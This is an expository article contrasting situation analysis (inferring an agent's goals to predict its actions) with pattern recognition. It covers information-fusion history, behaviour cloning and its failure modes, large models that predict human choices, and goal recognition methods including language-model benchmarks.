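# Situation analysis in machines: modelling goals and predicting actions, compared with pattern recognition

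## What situation analysis is and how it differs from pattern recognition

Situation analysis means working out what is going on, including the goals of whoever is acting, and using that account to predict what happens next. For a single agent (anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program), this means working out why it is doing something and what it will do next. A driver analyses a situation when he works out that the driver ahead is looking for a parking space and so expects the car to stop at the first gap. Pattern recognition assigns a label or a continuation to an input because the input resembles earlier ones. For example, a spam filter marks a message as junk because the wording is close to that of older junk.

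Situation analysis and pattern recognition often yield the same predictions, so it is hard to tell from outside which of them a system is doing. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the phrase "situation analysis". They study its parts under other names: goal recognition (inferring which goal an observed agent pursues), goal reasoning (how an agent handles its own goals), and self-prediction and introspection, where the agent is the system itself.

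### A delivery robot at a junction

For example, a robot carries parcels down an office corridor that forks at the end, with room A to the left and room B to the right. In 90 of 100 logged runs, the parcel was for room A.

The robot is the agent. A state is the set of facts on which its choice can depend at a given moment. Here, those facts are that the robot is at the junction and that the parcel on board has a certain address. Its possible actions are turning left and turning right. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that gives the agent's action in each state. This robot's policy is to turn left with a parcel for room A and right with a parcel for room B. A goal is a condition or quantity that the agent's choice of actions tends to bring about, and that changes those choices when it changes. On a run to room A, the goal is that the parcel ends up in room A. If the parcel were readdressed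 to room B, the robot would turn right instead, whereas repainting the corridor would not affect its turn.

Under this minimal definition, a two-line rule is enough for the robot to have a goal, and the robot need not contain any representation of room A. Whether an agent also represents its goal, and could reconsider it, is a separate question.

Now put an observer at the junction who cannot read the address. The robot looks the same on every run. An observer who only counts turns will predict "left" each time and will be right on 90 of the 100 logged runs. The arithmetic behind that figure is

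P(left) = P(parcel for A) × 1 + P(parcel for B) × 0 = 0.9.

So the 0.9 is a fact about the post. The robot itself is entirely regular: it always turns left for A and never for B. A second observer saw which shelf the parcel came from, knows that one shelf serves each room, and works out the address from that. This observer gets the other ten runs right too, and can also answer the "why" question, to which the first observer can reply only that the robot usually goes left. (A program can make the second observer's inference by calculation.)

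### Where the term comes from

"Situation analysis" is a term from information fusion, the branch of engineering that combines reports from several sensors or sources into one picture. In the mid-1980s the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a body of the US defence department, set up a panel on information fusion, which produced a model that divides the work into numbered levels. Level 1, object assessment, determines what each object is and where it is. Level 2, situation assessment, derives relations among entities, according to *Issues and Challenges in Situation Assessment (Level 2 Fusion)*. Level 3, impact assessment, considers what the situation might lead to and what could be done about it. This level was originally called threat assessment, according to Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*.

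Sensors alone are not enough to get from the first level to the second. *An Expanded Framework for Situation Control* (2022), a review of the field, treats a situation as a set of entities connected by relations, and points out that conventional sensors such as radars cannot observe a relation. A radar return gives a missile's position and heading, but a person or a program has to infer that its target is a tanker and not the frigate beside it.

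Jean Roy, a scientist at Canada's defence research centre in Valcartier, argued for the wider term in *From Data Fusion to Situation Analysis* (2001). He defined situation analysis as the process of examining a situation, its parts and how they are related, to give a decision maker situation awareness and maintain it. A fact sheet from the same centre, *SEATS: A Simulation Environment for the Analysis of the Tactical Situation* (April 2002), gives nearly the same definition. It also lists estimating the intentions of threatening parties among the tasks, and describes situation assessment as one intermediate step.

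The "situation awareness" in that definition is the state of knowledge that the process is supposed to produce. The standard account of it is by Mica Endsley, who studied pilots and other operators of complex equipment. The National Research Council's *Situation Awareness* (1998) gives her definition in three parts: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status in the near future. For someone watching the delivery robot, perception is seeing it reach the junction with a parcel, comprehension is grasping that it is on its way to room B, and projection is expecting a right turn. When the element under observation is an agent, then, comprehension has to cover the "why" question and projection the "what next". (Researchers who study language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, use "situational awareness" more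 narrowly, for a model's knowledge that it is a model and of the circumstances it is running in, such as whether it is under test.)

*Multiple Hypothesis Situation Analysis Support System Prototype* (Roy and Bergeron Guyard, 2010) shows how quickly one observation can lead to many possible inferences. In its example, the frigate Ville de Québec is protecting a tanker, with other ships nearby, when its radar reports a contact. The analyst takes the contact for a missile, infers that its target is the frigate, and projects that the frigate will launch decoys. Only the contact is an observation. It may be a false alarm. If it is a missile, its target may be the tanker or one of the other ships, and the commander's response depends on which ship he believes is the target. The software lays out the example's six hypotheses as a tree with three questions in sequence: what is the contact, what is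 it aimed at, and what will the frigate do?

That third question depends on what the commander believes, which need not be what is true. Situation analysis of agents keeps running into this.

Roy and Bergeron Guyard say that their program manipulates containers regardless of what the analyst writes in them. It only tracks which hypotheses exclude which others, so the situation analysis was done by the human. Whether a machine can do that analysis is a much harder question, and the fusion levels give the task a name but don't show whether a machine can do it.

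Engineers want a projection as well as a good description of the present. *An Expanded Framework for Situation Control* notes that time passes between recognising a situation and acting on it, so a system has to project its estimate forward to the moment of action. The review adds that anyone estimating a situation should decide early whether natural causes or an adversary are driving it. Unlike a flood, an opponent has goals and may arrange the evidence so that the observer infers the wrong ones.

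### Why did Ivanov pay cash?

*ANALYST* (1981) distinguished situation analysis from pattern recognition quite sharply two decades before Roy's paper. The unsigned note, from the Stanford computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, describes a planned program that would scan an intelligence database for clues to an adversary's beliefs and goals.

In its example, a report comes in from Damascus that Major Alexei Ivanov went to the airport, bought a ticket to Moscow for cash and left on the next flight. The database holds the general fact that Russians usually buy their tickets through Intourist, the Soviet travel agency. Because Ivanov departed from that pattern, the program searches for a motive. It conjectures that he was in a hurry because something had suddenly called him to Moscow. It then finds that he had earlier accepted an invitation he could not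 keep if he was in Moscow, which supports the conjecture. Now suppose that Ivanov is a radar expert. The database also holds the general fact that when one side learns how a radar varies its frequency, the other side wants to change the variation. From this the program conjectures that the Russians think their adversary will soon know the frequency pattern of a particular radar.

Pattern recognition is needed in this example because the cash is odd only in comparison with a normal pattern. But the conclusion, a belief held in Moscow about what the other side is about to find out, isn't a regularity in the travel records, so sorting tickets by similarity wouldn't reveal it. According to the note, to explain an adversary's unknown activity, a program must conjecture a goal and its relation to other goals, beliefs that make the goal look desirable and attainable, and a means of reaching it that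 would produce the observations. The pattern recognition programs of the time, by contrast, "find patterns in observed data rather than introduce new entities" to explain the data.

Two of the difficulties listed in *ANALYST* matter well beyond databases. One is that facts about what people know follow different rules from other facts. Suppose Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mike's number is the same as Mary's. If Pat dials Mike's number, he has dialled Mary's. But it does not follow that he knows Mary's number, because he may not know that the two share a line. A program that treats the two numbers as interchangeable will correctly conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number but wrongly conclude that he knows it, and will then mispredict what he does when he wants to reach her.

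The other difficulty is that a new fact could always overturn an explanation of this kind. The program concludes "in a hurry" because it has no other explanation. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, so the program needs a kind of reasoning that lets it withdraw conclusions. In the example, the broken invitation is independent evidence of the hurry, but there is no such evidence for the radar conjecture, and a sick relative in Moscow would also explain the ticket.

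Brenden Lake and three colleagues made a similar distinction for neural networks in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They contrasted learning as pattern recognition, which finds the features that predict a label or a score, with learning as model building, in which the learner forms an account of what causes what and uses it to explain, imagine and plan. One of their examples is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops across ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network had about 924 hours of experience, while the professional player in the comparison had about two. A person who has learned Frostbite can, without further practice, switch to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by as little as possible. The network had learned only which joystick moves led to a high score from each screen, so it would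 have needed retraining for each new goal.

The Frostbite example concerns an older kind of network with a single goal built into its training. A user can give a current language model a new goal in a line of instruction, so the example does not show that neural networks in general belong under pattern recognition. It does suggest testing a system by changing only the goal and observing what happens to the output.

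### The view that it is all pattern matching

Some researchers see no distinction between situation analysis and pattern recognition. In *Rethinking Intelligence*, Diau argues that human intelligence is entirely pattern matching over stored experience, including the abilities that situation analysis is supposed to need. He says people plan by recalling a similar episode and adjusting what worked then, and rarely search for a course of action. In his words, they "recognize their way forward". He says they understand other people by matching tone, gaze and history to a stored template, such as a betrayal or quarrel they have encountered before, rather than by simulating anyone's mind.

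His evidence comes from published psychology and from language models. People make systematic errors that seem to come from relying on resemblance where it misleads them. They stereotype, attribute conduct to character while neglecting circumstances, and see purposes in natural processes that have none. Experts in chess and medicine often recognise the answer instead of deriving it. Language models trained only to predict the next piece of text do well at tasks that supposedly required reasoning.

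Part of this is surely right, and the fusion tradition already allowed for it. Pattern matching plays a large role in Endsley's account, where an experienced operator matches the scene to a stored prototype and gets comprehension and projection almost at once. The argument from error is weaker. Someone who reasons about goals with a bad model of people will also make systematic errors, so blaming a late colleague's laziness when the train broke down is as consistent with a poor inference about motives as with a poor match. The argument from language models depends on the assumption that they work by pattern matching, which is itself in dispute.

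Another problem is how much the phrase has to cover. Diau distinguishes matches based on superficial resemblance from matches based on structural fit, and blames the errors on the superficial ones. But if a structural match can include an agent's goal, its beliefs and the means available to it, then what Diau calls a good match is very close to what *ANALYST* describes as a conjecture. The disagreement is then largely about terminology, because Diau's theory still makes the important distinction, but as one between superficial and structural matches.

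It is better to distinguish the two by behaviour, because we can do that without first settling what the mechanism is. A system analyses the situation to the extent that its predictions change correctly when the goal changes and the surface stays the same. At the junction, the surface is the corridor, the look of the robot and the long run of left turns. If the parcel comes from room B's shelf, an observer who counts turns still predicts "left", while one who reasons from the shelf to the address switches to "right". The predictor must have some clue to the goal, or it could not pass this test. The change must also be correct, because a predictor that wavers at random changes its answers too.

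One objection is that a slightly better table would also pass. With a column added for the shelf, the log alone is enough to produce "shelf one, left; shelf two, right", without any information about rooms or deliveries. With two rooms and two shelves, behaviour cannot distinguish this table from an understanding of the robot's purpose. But if the building opens room C, off the right-hand corridor and with its own shelf, the table has no row for it. A predictor that uses the floor plan and the fact that the robot takes each parcel to its room will predict "right" before the first run. This is why the criterion includes the phrase "to the extent that": a system can pass for the goals in its records and fail for new ones, and the wider the range of changes it predicts correctly, the less of its success a table can explain. Diau could answer that the successful predictor merely matched room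 C to the stored structure "parcel goes to its room". That may be right, but the prediction is equally good under either description, and choosing between them would require examining how the predictor works internally.

The criterion also avoids the circular reasoning that critics have found in the older concept of situation awareness, where people conclude that an operator had lost awareness because he made a mistake, and then explain the mistake by the loss of awareness. Experimenters can base tests on the criterion by fixing the change of goal and the right answer beforehand, but they need to know the agent's goal independently of its behaviour. This is easy with the delivery robot, because the parcel shows the address, but people and language models have no such record of their goals.

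## Predicting actions from past patterns

A predictor that ignores goals needs only a log of what the agent did in each state, and such logs are plentiful. This is the easiest way to predict an agent's actions, and it works well as long as the agent's future situations and behaviour resemble those in the log.

### Building the predictor

The builder first collects pairs of a state and the action the agent took in it. Each of the delivery robot's 100 logged runs gives one pair, made up of the view at the junction and the turn the robot took, "left" or "right". The log does not include the address or the shelf. The builder sets some pairs aside for testing and chooses a model that gives every possible action a probability in each state. The model can be anything from a table of counts to a network with billions of adjustable numbers.

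Training then adjusts those numbers, written θ, to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

L(θ) = −(1/N) × Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of pairs, and π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the action the agent took in state sᵢ. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss steeply. Since the robot looks the same on every run, a model of it has only one number to learn, the probability p of a left turn. The model's loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of about 0.33 at p = 0.9.

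Finally, the builder runs the model on the held-out pairs and counts how often the model's most probable action matches the recorded one. For the robot, that action is always "left", which is correct 90% of the time.

If the fitted model acts in the agent's place, the method is called behaviour cloning. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) describes it as supervised learning with the state as the feature and the action as the label. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine trace it to Widrow and Smith's 1964 paper *Pattern-recognizing control systems*.

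Predicting actions from past patterns is comparatively easy because a log of actions already contains the labels, whereas a person has to label a photograph "cat" before a network can learn from it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in expert games, as Rovatsos recounts in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*. The label for each position was the move the expert had played. Scoring is just as easy, because held-out accuracy is one number that can be computed without running the agent again.

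That number holds only for runs like those in the log. On the runs to room B, "always left" scores 0%. If a department moves and half the parcels now go to room B, the rule scores 50%. The model's loss rises from 0.33 to about 1.20, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gives each turn an even chance, because the old model still gives a left turn a probability of 0.9. A log of a million old runs would not have helped, since it would only have made the estimate of 0.9 more precise. Rovatsos points out that AlphaGo's designers similarly assumed that their collection of past games was representative of how expert players behave.

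### Causal confusion

More information would have helped the robot's observer, but it can also make a cloned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues describe two networks that learn to drive from the same images of the road and dashboard, except that the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes. Both networks fit the driver's record well, but the network trained with the dashboard visible drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light and the braking occur together in the record, so the network has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause. When the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't start braking when there is a pedestrian in the road.

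The researchers also tested the idea behind the car thought experiment on MountainCar (a car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two versions of a network with the same design and the same expert demonstrations. One version also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. For the other version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.

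All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When they had to act, the networks that were not given the previous action as input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations to get there, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower held-out loss but played worse. Experts often repeat their last action, so a network can predict them well by copying that action, even though it plays poorly that way.

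De Haan and colleagues find the same symptom in Wang and colleagues' published results on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Some of the networks in Wang's study also received the car's recent path.

| Network | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

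The network that predicted the log better drove about half as far. The spread in collisions is wide, and Wang's experiment was not designed to isolate causal confusion, so this evidence is weaker than the Atari and control results. But the misleading input here was an ordinary one that nobody had planted.

Intervention can identify the true causes. If an experimenter switches the brake light on and off by hand, the human driver's braking doesn't change, so the light is not a cause. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of its n inputs. They then let it act with different subsets and favoured those that earned more reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, this picked out the true causes within tens of episodes. The method requires inputs that separate into distinct factors. It also requires either an expert to question or a reward to measure,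 so a log and a held-out score are no longer enough. The problem is still under study. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and turns the light on.

### Compounding error

A policy that relies on the right inputs will still make occasional mistakes. In a held-out test, each mistake affects only one entry, because the next entry again shows a state that the expert reached. When the policy is acting, a mistake can lead to a state the expert never reached, for which the log has no example, so another mistake becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if a policy errs with probability e per step on the expert's states, its total loss over T steps can be up to the order of T²e, which grows with the square of the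 task's length.

For a run of T = 50 steps with an error rate of e = 0.01 per step, the policy would take T × e = 0.5 wrong steps on average if mistakes did not affect later steps. The T²e bound is 2,500 × 0.01 = 25 wrong steps, or half the run.

The square is easiest to see when the policy never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step t then spoils that step and every later one, or T − t + 1 steps in all. Multiplying by e and adding up over all t gives eT(T + 1)/2, or 12.75 steps. This counts a few runs twice, since a policy can leave the track only once, and the exact figure is about 10.9. That is well under 25 but more than twenty times the 0.5 expected from the held-out error. Doubling T doubles T × e to 1 and quadruples T²e to 100. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²e, because a run of T steps cannot lose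 more than T.

This is a worst case. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn but can drive back to the junction loses only a few steps. With a limited set of discrete actions, changing the loss alone may be enough to stop performance getting worse with the length of the task, according to work by Foster and colleagues cited in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). With continuous actions such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps even when the system being controlled is stable, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Expert data that covers a wide range of states avoids this. Another remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, but that requires an expert with time to answer.

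Errors do not accumulate when an observer predicts one action at a time and sees what the agent actually does before predicting the next, because each prediction starts from the true state. To predict ten steps ahead, the observer has to feed the model its own guesses, so an early error can carry into later predictions.

### How well large models predict people

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied this method on a very large scale. They created a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses. For participants left out of the training data, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, against 0.58 for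 Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models psychologists had designed for the individual tasks. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for the specialised models.

Centaur also did well on some new conditions. Its training data included a task about spaceships searching for treasure, and it predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than the specialised model did (a loss of 0.51 against 0.61). None of its training tasks had three options, but on a gambling task that did, its loss was 0.42 against the specialised model's 0.98. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data (1.65 against 1.92), although a loss of 1.65 means that it gave a typical answer a probability of only 0.19.

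The magic carpets change the story but not the task, so they are a fair test of whether a pattern holds in a new story, but not of whether it holds when the goal changes. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test comes closer to testing a change of goal, because the rule for sorting the cards changes during the test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that on this test, which was not in Centaur's training data, a model built for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur sorted the cards itself, it made substantially more errors than people do, both by sticking to the old rule and by failing to keep using the right one.

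Centaur's skill is also specific to people. Binz and colleagues tested it on a study in which participants predict another player's moves in economic games. It predicted human players with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent with matched statistics with 35%. They count this in its favour because the human participants had shown the same weakness, but it is a drawback for predicting agents in general.

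Critics doubt that any of this amounts to a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, see a fundamental limit in how it understands instructions. However, their tests covered only four tasks, and Centaur still did best when it had the full context, as Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes. The training method doesn't settle the matter, because a network that learns from patterns alone may come to hold a model of goals. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulations to look for new theories. The simulations were probably useful there because the task was close to the training data, gave no feedback and had independent trials. For tasks further from the training data, the paper recommends turning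 to human participants.

This kind of prediction also suits questionnaires. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model that uses some of a person's answers or writings to predict others that the researchers have withheld. Its mean accuracy over 29 domains was 0.504, against 0.393 to 0.418 for frontier language models, and the advantage extended to new people and to domains outside its prediction training. Most of these domains are surveys, so the result is better evidence that Chiron can predict survey answers than that it can predict actions.

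Everyday action is much harder to predict. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues used a vision-language model to turn a month of phone screenshots from 20 people into about 360,000 described actions (*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, 2026). Each predictor was given 16 actions and forecast the next eight, and another language model rated the match from 0 to 1. Plain behaviour cloning scored 0.21, hardly better than giving the same network a few examples (0.20). Their system, LongNAP, scored 0.38. Before predicting, it writes a note on what the user seems to be doing and uses it to look up earlier notes about the same person, such as a habit of putting off writing. Only 17.1% of its forecasts reached 0.5, the level at which the forecast and the real sequence mostly agree. Its lead over the best alternative fell from 39% to 13% for people outside the training set.

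The ratings call for some caution because the model that produced them also supplied LongNAP's training reward, so the system may have learned to make forecasts that this model rates highly. Human judgement is therefore an important check, and two of the researchers preferred LongNAP's forecasts in 79% of pairwise comparisons.

For *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 800 hours of one volunteer's life through camera glasses and added recordings of six other people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, frontier models scored 0.32 to 0.34 on predicting the next action, counting the best of three guesses. Repeating the last action scored 0.19. Over ten actions, the models' scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.19, and the score for repetition fell to 0.14. The researchers attribute the drop to compounding errors, though part of it must be that the more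 distant future is harder to predict by any method. They also noticed that the models tend to predict that the current activity will continue, so that someone who is studying keeps studying, whereas a real person might see something on a shelf and get up to look at it.

More history did not help much by itself. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a system that could search the person's earlier records did no better than the best models that saw only the last 50 events. *Before You Say It* (2026), on predicting what someone will say next, reports a score of 0.502 when the model saw all the past conversations and 0.597 when it worked from patterns extracted from them. In *DRACULA* (2026), language models given a few examples did little better than chance at predicting which steps a user would want a research assistant program to take. The user's past selections were a better guide than the user's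 self-description, but the models may still have struggled to infer the preferences behind those selections.

### When a pattern predictor is enough

Suppose the office wants the correct door at the end of the corridor to open before the robot arrives. A controller that always opens the left-hand door is correct nine times in ten, and when it is wrong the robot waits a second. Nobody needs to know why the robot is going left, so reading addresses would waste money as long as the same share of the post goes left.

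One example is software that suggests a spreadsheet user's next edit. *A Benchmark and Framework for Evaluating Next Action Predictions in Spreadsheets* (2026) evaluates such programs mainly by the share of the user's actions that their suggestions save. If a job of 40 edits takes 30 with the suggestions, the saving is 25%. Rejecting a bad suggestion takes only a glance, and the user then carries on, so a mistake does not lead the program into unfamiliar states. Some of the predictors are small networks, with 135 or 360 million parameters, that work from a sliding window of recent edits and do not need information about the spreadsheet's purpose.

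## Inferring an agent's goal from what it does

A controller that always opens the left-hand door is not good enough when a wrong guess has serious consequences, for instance if room A holds medical records and its door must stay shut during other deliveries. Someone then has to work out where this parcel is going. An observer who saw the shelf already knows, but any other observer has to infer the destination from the robot's movements, which is the task of goal recognition.

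### The four parts of the problem

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines a goal recognition problem by a domain, an initial state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. The domain lists the facts that can hold and the available actions, with what each action requires and changes. For the robot, the domain is the floor plan and the possible moves, and in the initial state the robot is at the junction with a parcel. The candidate goals are "parcel in room A" and "parcel in room B", and the observation might be a single right turn. The answer is a subset of the candidates, ideally containing only the true goal.

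The running example comes from Blocks World, a standard test domain in which an agent restacks blocks. Here the blocks carry letters, and the agent is building a stack that spells RED, BED or SAD. An observer who sees all six of its actions can tell that the word is RED. Without the last action, which puts the R on the E, it is much harder to tell, because RED and BED both need the E on top of the D. Missing observations like this are normal, and sensors also sometimes report actions that never happened.

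This set-up is easier than most real cases because the method is given a list of candidate goals that includes the true one. If the robot is going to a charging point beside room B, a method that can choose only between rooms A and B will still pick one of them, perhaps with great confidence.

Training data is also harder to get than for action prediction, because few logs record the agent's goal. Where such records exist, goal recognition can become ordinary pattern recognition. For example, GRNet (Chiari and colleagues, 2023) is a network trained on plans from a single domain to predict the goal from some of the actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes GRNet as fast and accurate but notes that it needs training data for each domain. The planning methods below need a description of the domain instead of examples.

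### Inverse planning

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed a model of how people understand each other's actions. The model assumes that people expect an agent to plan more or less rationally for its goals, given its beliefs about the world (the principle of rationality). A planner takes a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning runs a planner for every candidate goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the observed actions.

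For each candidate goal G, the program first computes the value Q of every action in every state to an agent with that goal. It then turns the values into probabilities, usually with

P(a | s, G) ∝ exp(b × Q_G(s, a)),

where a is an action and s a state. Better actions are therefore more likely. The number b expresses how dependable the agent is: at b = 0 it acts at random, and at a high b it almost always takes the best action. Multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions gives P(O | G), the probability that an agent with goal G would have acted as observed. Bayes' rule combines this with the prior P(G), which is the probability of the goal before the observation:

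P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Σ P(O | G′) × P(G′).

The sum runs over all the candidates. The log of past runs is still useful because it supplies the prior. An observer who has only counted turns starts with 0.9 for room A and 0.1 for room B, then updates those probabilities using what this robot does today.

The same model can predict an agent's next action by working out what an agent with each possible goal would do and weighting each answer by the probability of that goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) describes a model that infers an agent's goal in a simple animated world and predicts what the agent will do in new situations or when the constraints on it change. If someone blocks the right-hand corridor, for example, a planner with the goal "parcel in room B" can find another route.

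This method can take a lot of computing time. To find the values, the program normally goes through every action in every state repeatedly until they stop changing, and it has to do this for each candidate goal. This is quick for a corridor, but ten blocks can stand on a table in about 59 million arrangements, and each extra block multiplies that number.

### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, infer an agent's goal without computing a value for every state. For each candidate goal, they run an ordinary planning program twice, to find the cost of reaching the goal in a way that fits the observations and the cost of reaching it in a way that does not. Subtracting the second cost from the first gives D, the extra cost of complying with the observations. If D is large, the observed actions would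 have been an inefficient way for an agent to pursue that goal.

The method treats the odds of complying against not complying as exp(−b × D). Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, this gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × D)).

The probability is 0.5 when following the observed actions takes as long as avoiding them. It falls towards 0 as following them becomes a longer detour, and rises towards 1 if avoiding them would have been the detour.

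Suppose a back passage joins the two arms of the robot's corridor, so it can reach either room from either side, but going the wrong way round takes four extra steps. The robot turns right. For room A, complying with that observation costs four extra steps, so D = 4. For room B, it saves four, so D = −4. With b = 0.5, the two likelihoods are

P(right | A) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) = 0.12

P(right | B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88.

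With the priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of room B after the turn is

(0.88 × 0.1) / (0.88 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.9) = 0.45.

Although the robot has turned towards room B, room A is still slightly more likely to be its goal, because so much of the post goes there. Suppose the robot reaches a second fork where the wrong choice would again add four steps, and again takes the way to room B. If the second choice is independent of the first given the goal, the same calculation, starting from 0.45, raises the probability of room B to about 0.86.

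These figures depend heavily on b. With b = 2, the first turn alone would have raised the probability of room B from 0.1 to more than 0.99. That would be the better answer for this robot, because it never takes a wrong turn, but the observer can't know this about the robot from a log that records only turns. To estimate b, the observer also needs to know the destination on some runs.

Twenty candidate goals require forty runs of the planner, and a new observation can change the results, so the program may have to repeat them all. Each run can be slow. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so in practice every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst problems. Modern planners still solve many problems quickly because they search for one good plan and ignore most of the states. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the agent and the observer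 have complete information about the initial state.

### Counting landmarks

Pereira and colleagues infer the goal from landmarks, which takes less computation. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. For example, the agent must be holding the R before it can put the R on the E. Their program finds the landmarks of each candidate goal, calculates the proportion the agent has already achieved, and returns the goals with the highest proportion.

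To find landmarks, the program works backwards from the goal. If every action that could bring about a known landmark requires some other fact, that fact may be a landmark too. The program tests the fact by removing all the actions that would make it true. If the problem can no longer be solved, the fact is a landmark. The test runs in polynomial time because it uses a simplified version of the domain in which actions never undo anything. Finding every landmark would be as hard as planning, so the program finds only some of them.

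Landmarks also help with missing observations. If an agent must pass through points A, B, C and D in that order, and the observer sees it only at C, the program counts A and B as achieved too.

In the word-building example, the observer sees two actions: the agent lifts the E off the A and puts it on the D. Pereira and colleagues count 6 of 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. The program returns every goal whose score is within a set threshold of the best score. With a threshold of zero, it returns only RED. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, it also returns BED, which is a sensible precaution when actions may be missing.

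RED leads by only one landmark, and three of its six were already true before any block moved. The scores are not probabilities, and they don't account for how often agents build each word. Counting landmarks can also miss evidence that comparing plan costs would detect. With the back passage open, the robot's right turn is not a landmark for room B, because the robot could have gone left and round the back. The turn would therefore leave both scores unchanged, although it raised the probability of room B from 0.1 to 0.45 in the calculation above.

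The main advantage of using landmarks is speed. The program finds the landmarks once, then makes a number of comparisons proportional to goals × landmarks per goal × observed actions. A typical Blocks World problem in Gusmão and colleagues' tests has about 20 candidate goals, 16 landmarks per goal and 14.5 actions in the full plan, so it needs fewer than 5,000 comparisons. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) introduced a method of this kind and reported that it was ten times as fast as the best existing one, and more accurate.

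### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model can attempt the same task without a planner. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models the domain, the initial state, the candidate goals and the observed actions in the formal notation that planning programs use, with no worked examples. Each model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to one, then list the highest-scoring goal or goals and explain its answer.

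The problems came from four domains, Blocks World, Campus, Driverlog and Dock-Worker Robots. Campus is a small domain with short plans and two candidate goals. Driverlog, which involves moving drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven candidate goals. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven, but its plans average 52 actions. The models received about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions in each plan. In Blocks World, 10% was about two actions.

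The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, OpenAI's smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B, and Qwen 3.5-9B from Alibaba. Landmark counting was the baseline. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was anywhere in the returned list. Precision also takes the length of the list into account: a correct answer scores 1 if it names one goal, one half if it names two, and so on. The averages over all the problems were:

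| Recogniser | Accuracy at 10% seen | Accuracy at 30% | Accuracy at 100% | Goals returned at 10% | Goals returned at 100% | Precision at 10% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 59.4% | 98.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 96.9% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9% | 66.3% |
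| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 44.8% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0% | 23.9% |

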